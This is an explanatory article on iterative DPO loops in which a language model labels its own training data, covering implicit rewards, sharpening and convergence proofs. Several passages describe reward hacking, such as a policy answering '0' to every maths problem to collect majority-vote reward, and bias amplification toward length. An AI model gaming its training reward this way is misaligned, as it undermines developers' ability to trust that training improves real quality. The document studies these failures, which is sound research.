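# When a language model's own reward labels its training data: circularity, its failures and the anchors that prevent them

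## What does it mean for a model to label its own training data?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. It can then continue a document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions the way a user would want, so developers add a second stage called post-training. Much of post-training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better answer in each pair. In the standard method people supply these labels, but in self-labelling the model being trained supplies them, either through a score computed from its own probabilities or by grading answers when prompted to. The model trains on the labelled answers, produces and labels new ones, and then trains on those.

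Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training changes.

### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. A comparison gives only an order, though, and training needs a quantity to increase. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the rewards fix how often a labeller prefers one answer to another:

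$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

Real labels fit this picture only loosely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that human judgments vary with factors such as culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the labelling screen, and that longer answers tend to look more helpful. Some prompts may have no single correct preference to recover.

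The older route to a tuned policy begins with an explicit reward model, a separate network that outputs a score for an answer. Developers fit it to the pairs by choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

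averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the policy as it stood before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures drift from it, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the policy produces, and $\beta$ sets the price of that drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging a price at all. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it trained on, so the policy should stay near them; and without the penalty the policy can shrink to a single high-reward answer.

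Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For one prompt, the objective above rearranges into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is $\pi_r$ itself. It is the reference model with every answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

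$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, because the sum runs over every possible answer. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and in that difference the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains of each answer's reward contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can report. Call it $s_\theta(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. DPO trains the policy directly on the gap between the winner's value and the loser's:

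$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Lowering this loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, most strongly for the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

The quantity $s_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward, which can be computed without further training for any model that has been through DPO. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has raised the log-probability of answer A by 12 and lowered that of answer B by 8. For an answer of 300 tokens (word-pieces), a shift of 12 is 0.04 per token. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 1.2 and −0.8. The gap is 2, which under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a labeller prefers A.

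This score measures how much training changed an answer's probability, so a very unlikely answer can still have a high implicit reward if training made it much more likely than before. Because $Z(x)$ has dropped out, the score can rank answers to the same prompt but can't compare answers to different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some policy's log-ratio can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Their theorem covers what a log-ratio can express, but how well a particular network, trained on a finite set of pairs, ranks new answers is an empirical question.

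### One round of iterative DPO

In its original form DPO is an offline method, which means that it trains once on a fixed stock of pairs. Iterative DPO refreshes the stock. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe it as closing the loop, and one round goes like this:

1. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every answer.
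3. Keep the answer with the highest score as $y_w$ and the one with the lowest as $y_l$.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.
5. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

$K$ can be small. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where the policy grades its own answers in words, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) drew four answers per prompt and discarded pairs with tied scores. They credit the name "iterative DPO" to a 2023 paper by Xu and others, whose scores came from a fixed external reward model. The loop is therefore older than the idea of letting the policy run it alone, and the two versions differ only in step 2.

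| Label source | Score for answer $y$ | Does training the policy change the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed external judge | Output of a separate reward model, or a grade from another language model, a person or a program | No |
| Prompted self-judge | Grade that the policy writes when asked to rate $y$ | Yes |
| Implicit reward | $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for $y$ | Yes |
| Confidence | For example, the average log-probability of the tokens in $y$ | Yes |
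| Majority vote | 1 if $y$ reaches the most common final answer among the samples, otherwise 0 | Yes |

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran the same iterative DPO algorithm twice on a small Gemma model, using an explicit reward model for the scoring step in one run and DPO's implicit reward in the other. *DeDPO* (2026), which tunes image generators, similarly compares labels from the current policy's implicit reward with labels from a pretrained vision-language model. The vision-language model's labels stay fixed once training starts.

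Step 4 makes the current policy the new reference, but a policy's log-ratio against itself is zero for every answer, so the implicit reward needs a different reference. DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), runs the loop on the implicit reward and compares the latest policy with the one from the round before. The winner in each new pair is the sampled answer whose probability the previous round of training raised most.

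The formula alone also doesn't determine which row of the table a loop belongs to. A developer could freeze the first DPO-tuned model and its reference model, then use that pair to score every later round. The scores would still be computed with the implicit reward formula, but the judge would be fixed and external because later training couldn't change it.

The last two rows come from reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable answer, chiefly mathematics and code. The policy samples a group of answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and the update raises the probability of those that score above the group's average, without forming pairs. The reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known solution. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that majority voting is the most common substitute when no solution is available. If five of eight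 samples end in 42, those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, whatever the true answer is.

Confidence rewards are based on the model's own probabilities instead of a vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe several in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* One rewards the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. Another, called self-certainty, rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, meaning that they concentrate on a few options. All of these rewards rely on the assumption that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a high probability under the policy does not establish that an answer is correct.

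These rewards are related to the implicit reward, but they measure the level of a probability rather than its change. He et al. also exclude general-purpose self-rewarding methods from their analysis. Evidence from majority voting in mathematics therefore applies to DPO loops only by analogy.

### Why people close the loop

Human labels cost money, and Wang and colleagues identify the cost of new preference data as a key limitation of DPO. Harder work also costs more to label. Yang and colleagues observe that direct evaluation becomes more expensive as a model's reasoning grows longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors on tasks near expert level. Hardly any labels exist in some settings, such as companies with large private collections of unlabelled text, which Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) consider in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*.

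Old preference pairs also become less useful as the policy changes, because they compare answers from an earlier model, and the current model's typical answers move away from those. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that further DPO training on a fixed dataset gives a worse policy than training on new answers with new labels.

A frozen reward model becomes outdated in a similar way. If it was trained on the initial policy's answers, the answers it grades become less and less like its training data as the policy improves, and it is not updated on the new ones. Yuan and colleagues hoped to remove this limit by using one network to both write and grade answers, so that training it to follow instructions might also improve its grading.

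If people supply the standard, their ability may limit the model's, and Yuan and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. People can also be poor judges of systems that are far from superhuman. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often.

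The arguments from cost and stale pairs support labelling fresh answers automatically, but a fixed external judge can do that too. The arguments for self-labelling in particular are the ageing judge and the human ceiling. The ceiling argument is incomplete, because the implicit reward learned its standard from human pairs, and taking people out of the later rounds does not by itself raise that standard above theirs. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) still makes a respectable theoretical case that the loop can help. It derives guarantees for a model that serves as both policy and reward model, with performance improving at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of samples $n$.

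### What makes the loop circular

Every version of iterative DPO contains some feedback, because the policy writes the answers it will train on. We call the loop circular when the labels also depend on the parameters they will be used to update. If $\theta_t$ is the policy's parameters at round $t$ and $\phi$ is the parameters of a fixed external judge, then training with that judge uses answers from $\theta_t$ and labels from $\phi$, whereas with self-labelling both come from $\theta_t$. A fixed judge may be wrong, and the policy may drift towards its mistakes, but those mistakes don't change between rounds, so an investigator can find them. When the labels come from $\theta_t$, an update that entrenches an error in the answers can also entrench it in the grading.

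When the implicit reward labels the pairs and each round of DPO starts with a new reference model, the loss starts at even odds for every pair. The update therefore pushes the winner up again, even if the last round already did so.

Tan and colleagues call the result a self-confirming loop and measure its tightness with a coupling score, which is one minus the average gap between the reward used in training and the reward that the policy's own samples would have produced. The score is 1 for pure self-labelling. When they varied the coupling on arithmetic problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, tighter coupling strengthened correct updates where the majority answer was right and incorrect updates where it was wrong.

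When a majority vote sets the label, one wrong label can make most of the rewards wrong. Suppose that five of eight samples give the wrong answer 42, two give the right answer 36 and one gives something else. The five wrong samples are rewarded and the two right ones are not, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong. If 42 had been right, all eight rewards would have been correct. A wrong label does much less harm when the wrong answers are scattered. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty reward checkers, cites a run in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers seldom matched the wrong majority. This protection weakens as the policy grows more confident, because more of its samples then agree on the same mistake.

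### Three failures, and what an anchor is

*Bias amplification* is the growth, from round to round, of a tendency that the labels favour for reasons other than quality. The standard example is length. When Chen and colleagues built pairs with the unadjusted implicit reward, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. A policy trained on such pairs starts the next round with longer answers, and the new labels can favour the longest of those. A bias that persists without growing is not amplification. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) score each model from 1 to 100 on a trait such as sycophancy, and count the trait as amplified only if the score is at least 15 points above the starting model's at the fourth cycle or later.

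*Reward hacking* means that the reward used in training rises while true quality falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, higher scores usually go with better answers, but strong optimisation then leads the policy to unusual answers for which this no longer holds. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes a case in which one model writes, another repeatedly evaluates the writing, and the evaluation score keeps rising as the writing gets worse. A bias can also grow without reward hacking, for example when answers become longer but stay equally good.

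*Collapse* is a model's loss of variety and ability. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every prompt. A policy that replies "0" to every mathematics problem collects the full majority-vote reward each time because its answers always match, so it has both collapsed and hacked its reward. The literature also uses "model collapse" in a broader sense, which *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes as a progressive departure from the original data distribution when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models. This can happen without any reward. That paper measures social bias separately because the usual collapse measures track the statistics of the text, not its fairness.

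An *anchor* is information or a constraint that limits the loop and does not come from the current policy's own judgment. For example, a test suite passes or fails generated code regardless of how probable the policy made it. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that any self-training system needs some kind of anchor, because a system that writes its own data has no internal criterion for telling good data from bad. The paper also argues that adding a second model as a checker is not enough, because the two models can start to cooperate tacitly. Most work on iterative DPO is less strict and accepts an outside reward model as a judge.

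Replay and the KL penalty anchor training in different ways. Replay mixes earlier human-labelled pairs into each new round, which keeps supplying outside information about which answers are better. The KL penalty adds no such information and only limits how far the policy can move from a reference model. In iterative DPO, the reference model is updated to the latest policy each round, so the penalty limits movement only within a round. Over many rounds, small changes can add up and take the policy far from the model that people last checked.

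## Can a round of self-labelling teach the model anything new?

The prompts are the only input to a self-labelling round that comes from outside the policy. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that this limit applies to self-training and explain why it sometimes helps anyway. They argue that a model can get better at producing the answers it already rates highly without learning anything about which answers deserve a high rating. A short calculation shows how far this explanation applies to a loop that uses the implicit reward.

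### What an ideal round does

Take DPO without its practical limits. The policy can represent any distribution over answers, every pair of answers appears in training, and optimisation continues until the loss can't fall any further. Suppose also that the labels are soft, meaning that each pair carries a probability instead of a verdict. A labeller with reward $r$ records that $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. The loss is lowest when the new policy predicts exactly the recorded probability for every pair, and equal probabilities mean equal gaps:

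$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)}{m(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y')}{m(y')}=r(y)-r(y')$$

Here $m$ is the reference model for training, and the formulas leave out the prompt because it is the same throughout. Only one distribution satisfies this for all pairs, namely $m(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ rescaled to sum to 1. In self-labelling the reward is itself a log-ratio, $\beta\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the latest policy and $q$ is the model that the scoring compares it with. The exponential undoes the logarithm, $\beta$ cancels, and the result is

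$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}\;\propto\; m\cdot\frac{p}{q}$$

The outcome depends entirely on the choice of $m$ and $q$. Let $\pi_0$ be the original reference model and $\pi_1$ the policy after one round of DPO on human labels.

If both scoring and training use $\pi_0$ as the reference, the next policy is $\pi_0\cdot\pi_1/\pi_0=\pi_1$, which is the same as the current one. The labels match the policy's existing preferences exactly, so the gradient averages to zero. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that, for a fixed reference model, a policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward.

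DICE, the method of Chen and colleagues, scores the latest policy against the one before it and trains from the latest policy, which gives $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\cdot\pi_t/\pi_{t-1}$. In logarithms, each round repeats the change that the previous round made. The log-ratio to the original reference therefore grows by a constant step:

$$\pi_t\;\propto\;\pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right)^{t}\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{\,t\,r_1/\beta}$$

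where $r_1$ is the reward learned from people. This is the policy that DPO would have reached from the human labels alone with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$. Three self-labelled rounds amount to dividing the original $\beta$ by 2, then by 3, then by 4. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove the identity behind the last step: raising the ratio between a tuned model and its reference to the power $\lambda$ gives the model that training with $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced. *RLVF* (2024) contains a close relative, in which the log-ratio of two policies serves as the reward and a smaller $\beta$ amplifies the difference between them.

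A loop can also keep scoring against $\pi_0$ while training from the latest policy. Then $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\cdot\pi_t/\pi_0$, so the log-ratio doubles each round and the effective $\beta$ falls to a half, a quarter and then an eighth of its original value. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) computes its rewards against the initial model throughout, so in an idealised version of its loop the log-ratio would double in this way if each round trained from the latest policy.

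### Three answers, four policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward learned from people doubles B's weight. The weights become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to 1.3, so B's probability is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The two moving loops then continue as follows.

| Policy | B's weight, scoring against the previous policy | B's probability | B's weight, scoring against the original reference | B's probability |
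|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ (human labels) | ×2 | 0.46 | ×2 | 0.46 |
| $\pi_2$ | ×4 | 0.63 | ×4 | 0.63 |
| $\pi_3$ | ×8 | 0.77 | ×16 | 0.87 |
| $\pi_4$ | ×16 | 0.87 | ×256 | 0.99 |

A stays 2.5 times as likely as C in every row. The human labels gave no reason to treat the two differently, and the later rounds don't add one.

Both loops end up at the answer with the highest implicit reward, however unlikely it was at the start, so an error too rare to matter in the first policy can determine what a later one does. Suppose a fourth answer, D, starts with a probability of 0.001, and noise in the human-labelled round triples its weight. In $\pi_1$, B is still 200 times as likely as D. In the slower loop, D's weight triples with every step while B's only doubles, so D overtakes B at $\pi_{15}$. In the faster loop, D overtakes B at $\pi_5$.

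The slower loop's reward in every round is $r_1$ plus a constant, so a given pair of responses gets the same label in the tenth round as in the first. A developer who froze $r_1$ and used it as a fixed external judge would get the same sequence of policies. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses iterative DPO with a fixed preference oracle and finds that each round brings the policy closer to the oracle's optimal distribution. This holds whenever that distribution earns at least as much reward as the new policy. An ideal self-labelling loop takes the same kind of path, but with the first batch of human labels, including its errors, in place of the oracle.

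A good result after two self-labelled rounds is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned something new, since the original $\beta$ may have been too large. Liu and colleagues offer a way to check this without further training. They mix the next-token scores of the tuned model and its reference to approximate a smaller $\beta$. In one demonstration, they asked a Zephyr model how to make a fake credit card. The untuned setting gave instructions, $\lambda=1$ gave a warning, and at $\lambda=10$ the warning began to lose coherence. In the ideal calculation, $\lambda=10$ corresponds to nine self-labelled rounds, but their method only approximates this because it applies the power token by token.

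### Signal and bias grow together

Suppose $r_1$ is the sum of a real quality signal and a bias towards length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives that a bias which adds an error of $\Delta r$ to the reward gap between two answers shifts their log odds under the policy by $\Delta r$ divided by the strength of the KL penalty. In the slower loop, the effective penalty at $\pi_t$ is $\beta/t$, so the shift is $t\,\Delta r/\beta$, and the same formula applies to the quality signal.

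Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, better quality adds 0.1 to the reward, and greater length adds 0.05. In $\pi_1$, quality multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 and length multiplies them by 1.6. By $\pi_4$ the factors are 55 and 7.4. Both effects have grown fourfold on the log scale, so quality still counts for twice as much as length. Repetition does not average the bias away, but in the ideal case it does not make the bias larger relative to the signal either. The harm occurs in pairs where length outweighs quality, because the worse answer becomes more likely relative to the better one in every round.

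### Hard labels remove the stopping point

In practice, self-labelling loops record only that the best of several answers beat the worst. CREAM's labelling rule gives a 1 if the first answer's implicit reward is at least as high as the second's, and a 0 otherwise. Such hard labels discard the size of the gap. A reward gap of 0.01 would give a soft label of 50.25% and a gap of 3 would give 95%, but the hard label is 100% for both. When a round starts at even odds, soft labels push the model about 180 times as hard on the clear pair as on the near-tie, while hard labels push it equally hard on both.

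With hard labels, the DPO loss also has no finite optimum. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin, the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, grows. With every pair in the data, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the top-ranked answer, even if that answer led by only 0.01. Hard labels also change the policy in the loop where soft labels left it unchanged. A pair that the policy predicts at 88% now has a label of 100%, so the gradient keeps widening the margin in the direction the policy already favoured.

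How much the policy changes then depends on when training stops. When the margin reaches 3, the push on a pair has dropped to about a tenth of its initial strength, but with $\beta=0.1$, the winner's probability relative to the loser's has already grown by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Chen and colleagues stop each round after 300 steps of 32 pairs, which is one pass through 9,600 pairs. In a hard-label loop, the step count and the learning rate largely control how much the policy changes, as $\beta$ does in the soft-label calculation, so the amount of change in one round is not fixed.

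Softening the labels makes the target margin finite again. Wang and colleagues prove that adding a penalty which pulls predictions towards 50% is equivalent to label smoothing, which means training partly on the reversed label. If the smoothed label gives the winner a probability of 90%, the best margin is $\log 9$, about 2.2. CREAM sets the amount of smoothing from the agreement between successive models' rankings, but it applies the same amount to the whole dataset, so near-ties and clear wins still have the same target margin.

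### What the ideal case leaves out

Under the soft-label calculation, retraining on the old human pairs with an updated reference would give the same policies as DICE, because both multiply the policy by $e^{r_1/\beta}$ each round. Chen and colleagues tested this on a Zephyr model. The second round of retraining on the human pairs took the win rate well below its starting value, while the second round of DICE raised the win rate further. Real training clearly departs from the calculation, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the self-labels, because DICE also used newly sampled answers and a length penalty.

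Circularity becomes a problem when training is imperfect. If every round reached the ideal policy exactly, the self-labelling loop would be equivalent to training with a frozen judge. Real rounds never do, and the next round's implicit reward includes the error along with the intended change. Suppose the round that produces $\pi_2$ accidentally adds 0.5 to an answer's log-probability. With a frozen judge, the error stays at 0.5. In the DICE loop, each of the next two rounds adds another 0.5, so the error reaches 1.5 by $\pi_4$.

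Finite sampling makes the loop slower to reward rare errors and equally slow to find rare good answers. With 16 samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 1.6% chance of appearing, so the loop will seldom label the mistaken answer D.

The ideal policy also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training therefore consistently reinforces a habit that the labels favour on many prompts, such as checking a calculation, while quirks specific to one prompt tend to cancel out. The habit can then carry over to prompts where the policy's own ranking was poor. This transfer is probably the best candidate for a gain that no choice of $\beta$ could have produced, but a consistent bias spreads across prompts in the same way.

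The length penalty adds something new, because a person decided that length should not earn reward. DICE subtracts $\alpha$ times the answer's length before ranking. In the soft-label calculation, that subtraction becomes part of the change that the next round repeats. If $\alpha$ stayed the same, the accumulated penalty on length would be 1, 3 and 6 units after one, two and three self-labelled rounds, while the learned reward would grow only to 2, 3 and 4 times its original size. A fixed penalty would eventually favour answers that are too short. Chen and colleagues choose $\alpha$ again each round so that winning and losing answers have about the same average length.

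Replay adds the original human labels back into the training data. Suppose people preferred one answer 60% of the time and the policy's soft label has drifted to 90%. If the two labels are weighted equally for the same pair, the best prediction is 75%, and the target margin falls from 2.2 to 1.1. In DICE, the replayed pairs come from the dataset that trained $\pi_1$, so they add no new judgments, but they help because the policy's later mistakes haven't altered them.

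### Sharpening: easier to find, but no better known

Huang and colleagues explain self-improvement without new information by pointing to a gap between checking and generating. A model can compute the probability of any given answer quickly, but finding its single most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known. Ordinary sampling may hardly ever produce that answer. They call it sharpening when training moves probability towards the answers that the model's own score rates highest, and for their theory they use the simplest score, $\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)$. Training on this reward with a KL penalty gives

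$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy concentrates on the base model's most likely answer, as *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) also points out.

This reward is a special case of the implicit reward because, up to a constant, $\log\pi$ is the log-ratio against a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. Sharpening on log-probability moves the model towards the answer that was most likely to begin with, whereas DICE moves it towards the answer whose probability the human labels raised most. The two rewards can also have opposite length biases. Log-probability favours short answers because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, while the unadjusted implicit reward in DICE favoured long ones.

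The number of samples needed for sharpening depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure as the average of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely answer to a prompt. They prove that in the worst case the number of samples must grow in proportion to this average. If the most likely answer appears once in a thousand samples, a method that learns only from samples will need thousands. A variant of DPO that deliberately explores can avoid this dependence for some classes of model.

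Their experiments found the effect on reasoning tasks. Drawing 50 answers and keeping the most likely one beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token) for many. Training Phi-3.5-mini on the selected answers then raised its accuracy over its own greedy decoding by 19% on the MATH benchmark, 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. These figures somewhat overstate the typical gain, because the researchers picked combinations that already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run. Drawing more samples sometimes made results worse. This happened with a small Llama model whose accuracy was too poor for its probabilities to be a useful guide, and with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where selecting for likelihood favoured short answers that skipped the working.

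Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the exact condition for sharpening to help on a given prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the power that sharpens the distribution, $P$ the chance of a correct answer, and $\delta$ the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(1-P)\,\delta$$

Sharpening helps when individual correct answers are, on average, more likely than wrong ones, and hurts when they are less likely. It can therefore hurt a model that is right most of the time. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.3 and the correct answer comes in seven wordings of 0.1 each, so the model is right 70% of the time. Squaring the probabilities gives the wrong answer a weight of 0.09 and the seven correct wordings a total weight of 0.07, so accuracy falls to 44%. A majority vote would have pooled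 the seven wordings and picked the correct answer.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, reach the same condition in general, showing that the gain in true reward depends on how that reward covaries with the model's own log-probability. The calculation also applies to the ideal DICE loop, with $r_1/\beta$ in place of log-probability. Average quality rises from one round to the next if quality and implicit reward covary positively among the current policy's answers. Those answers change as the loop runs, and early on they include many poor ones that correctly receive low rewards. Once those have gone, the remaining differences in reward may be mostly due to length or noise, and further rounds can undo the gain even though the reward function hasn't changed.

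The best degree of sharpening also varies between prompts. Xiao and colleagues tried powers from 1 to 16 on 20 questions from the MATH500 benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Among the questions they plotted, accuracy peaked at a power of 16 on one, was already perfect at 2 on another, and peaked in between on others. A loop that runs for the same number of rounds on every prompt will therefore sharpen too much on some and too little on others.

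### What the convergence theorems measure

Wang and colleagues prove that their two-step procedure converges. They alternate between choosing the labels that minimise the loss for the current policy and choosing the policy that minimises the loss for those labels. Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss can't go below zero, so it converges to some value.

The proof is short and establishes little. It shows that a number converges, but doesn't show that the policy does. It doesn't depend on the labels being correct, so it would apply equally to a model that began by preferring the worse answer in every pair. It assumes that the learning step has a solution, but with hard labels and an unrestricted policy, the preference loss has no minimum. It also treats the loss as one fixed function, although the loss is an average over answers sampled from the current policy, and those answers change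 every round.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* is more ambitious. Its reward in each round is the current policy's log-probability, and each round trains from the current policy. The analysis depends on $\kappa_0$, which is Huang and colleagues' coverage measure for the initial model. Its first theorem concerns a single round. For some hard problems, any algorithm that uses $n$ samples must fail on a share of prompts of at least about

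$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the algorithm can choose from. "Fail" means that the new policy gives its own likeliest answer a probability of at most one half. The threshold matters because above one half greedy decoding is certain to find that answer.

The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. The chance that the final policy gives its own top answer a probability of no more than $1-\delta$ (where $\delta$ is now a chosen tolerance) is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

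$$\frac{S+F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad F_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, and $c$ is the smallest probability that any policy in the run assigns to its top answer on any prompt. The term $F_T$ shrinks exponentially with $T$ while $S$ stays fixed, and the paper concludes that repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

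The definitions weaken that conclusion. The policies in the run include the initial one, so $\kappa_0$, an average of inverse probabilities, can't exceed $1/c$. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and further rounds can at most halve the bound for a single round. A weak initial model still affects the bound through $c$. The bound is almost uninformative for long answers. If each token of the likeliest 300-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $2\times10^{-14}$, and $n$ would have to be in the tens of trillions before $1/\sqrt{nc}$ fell below 1.

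The theorem also requires $\beta$ to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$, which makes each update very strong. With 10,000 samples and $\beta=0.01$, an ideal round raises every probability to the power 101, so a 51–49 split between two answers becomes 98–2.

Neither theorem involves human preference. If training raises the probability that a model gives a particular answer from 60% to 99%, that counts equally as a success whether the answer is right or wrong. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external preference, but it also presents the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The failure condition can't support that claim, because it doesn't distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones. On an open-ended prompt with many good answers, a model succeeds by this definition when it gives nearly the same answer every time, and this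 loss of variety marks the beginning of collapse.

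## How accurate is the implicit reward on the model's own answers?

Repeated self-labelling strengthens whatever ranking it starts with, so its value depends on how good that ranking is. Researchers usually measure the ranking's quality as accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. A self-labelling loop ranks the policy's own answers, but most published tests use answers from other models.

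### Tests on other models' answers

Lin and colleagues trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference pairs and compared how accurately they ranked responses, using three starting models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and three preference datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model doing better in 52% of comparisons. On five other datasets, the explicit model did better in over 90% of comparisons. Across all settings where the test data differed in distribution from the training data, the DPO policy's implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

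Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 76.7% on familiar data to 63.5% on the other datasets, and the explicit model's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 66.3%. Both drops are several times larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two on unfamiliar data.

One of their tests comes close to the conditions of a self-labeling loop. They kept the same prompts but took new answers from a Llama 3 model, before and after iterative DPO. The explicit reward model was again more accurate than the implicit one, but both were built on Gemma-2B, so neither was ranking its own answers.

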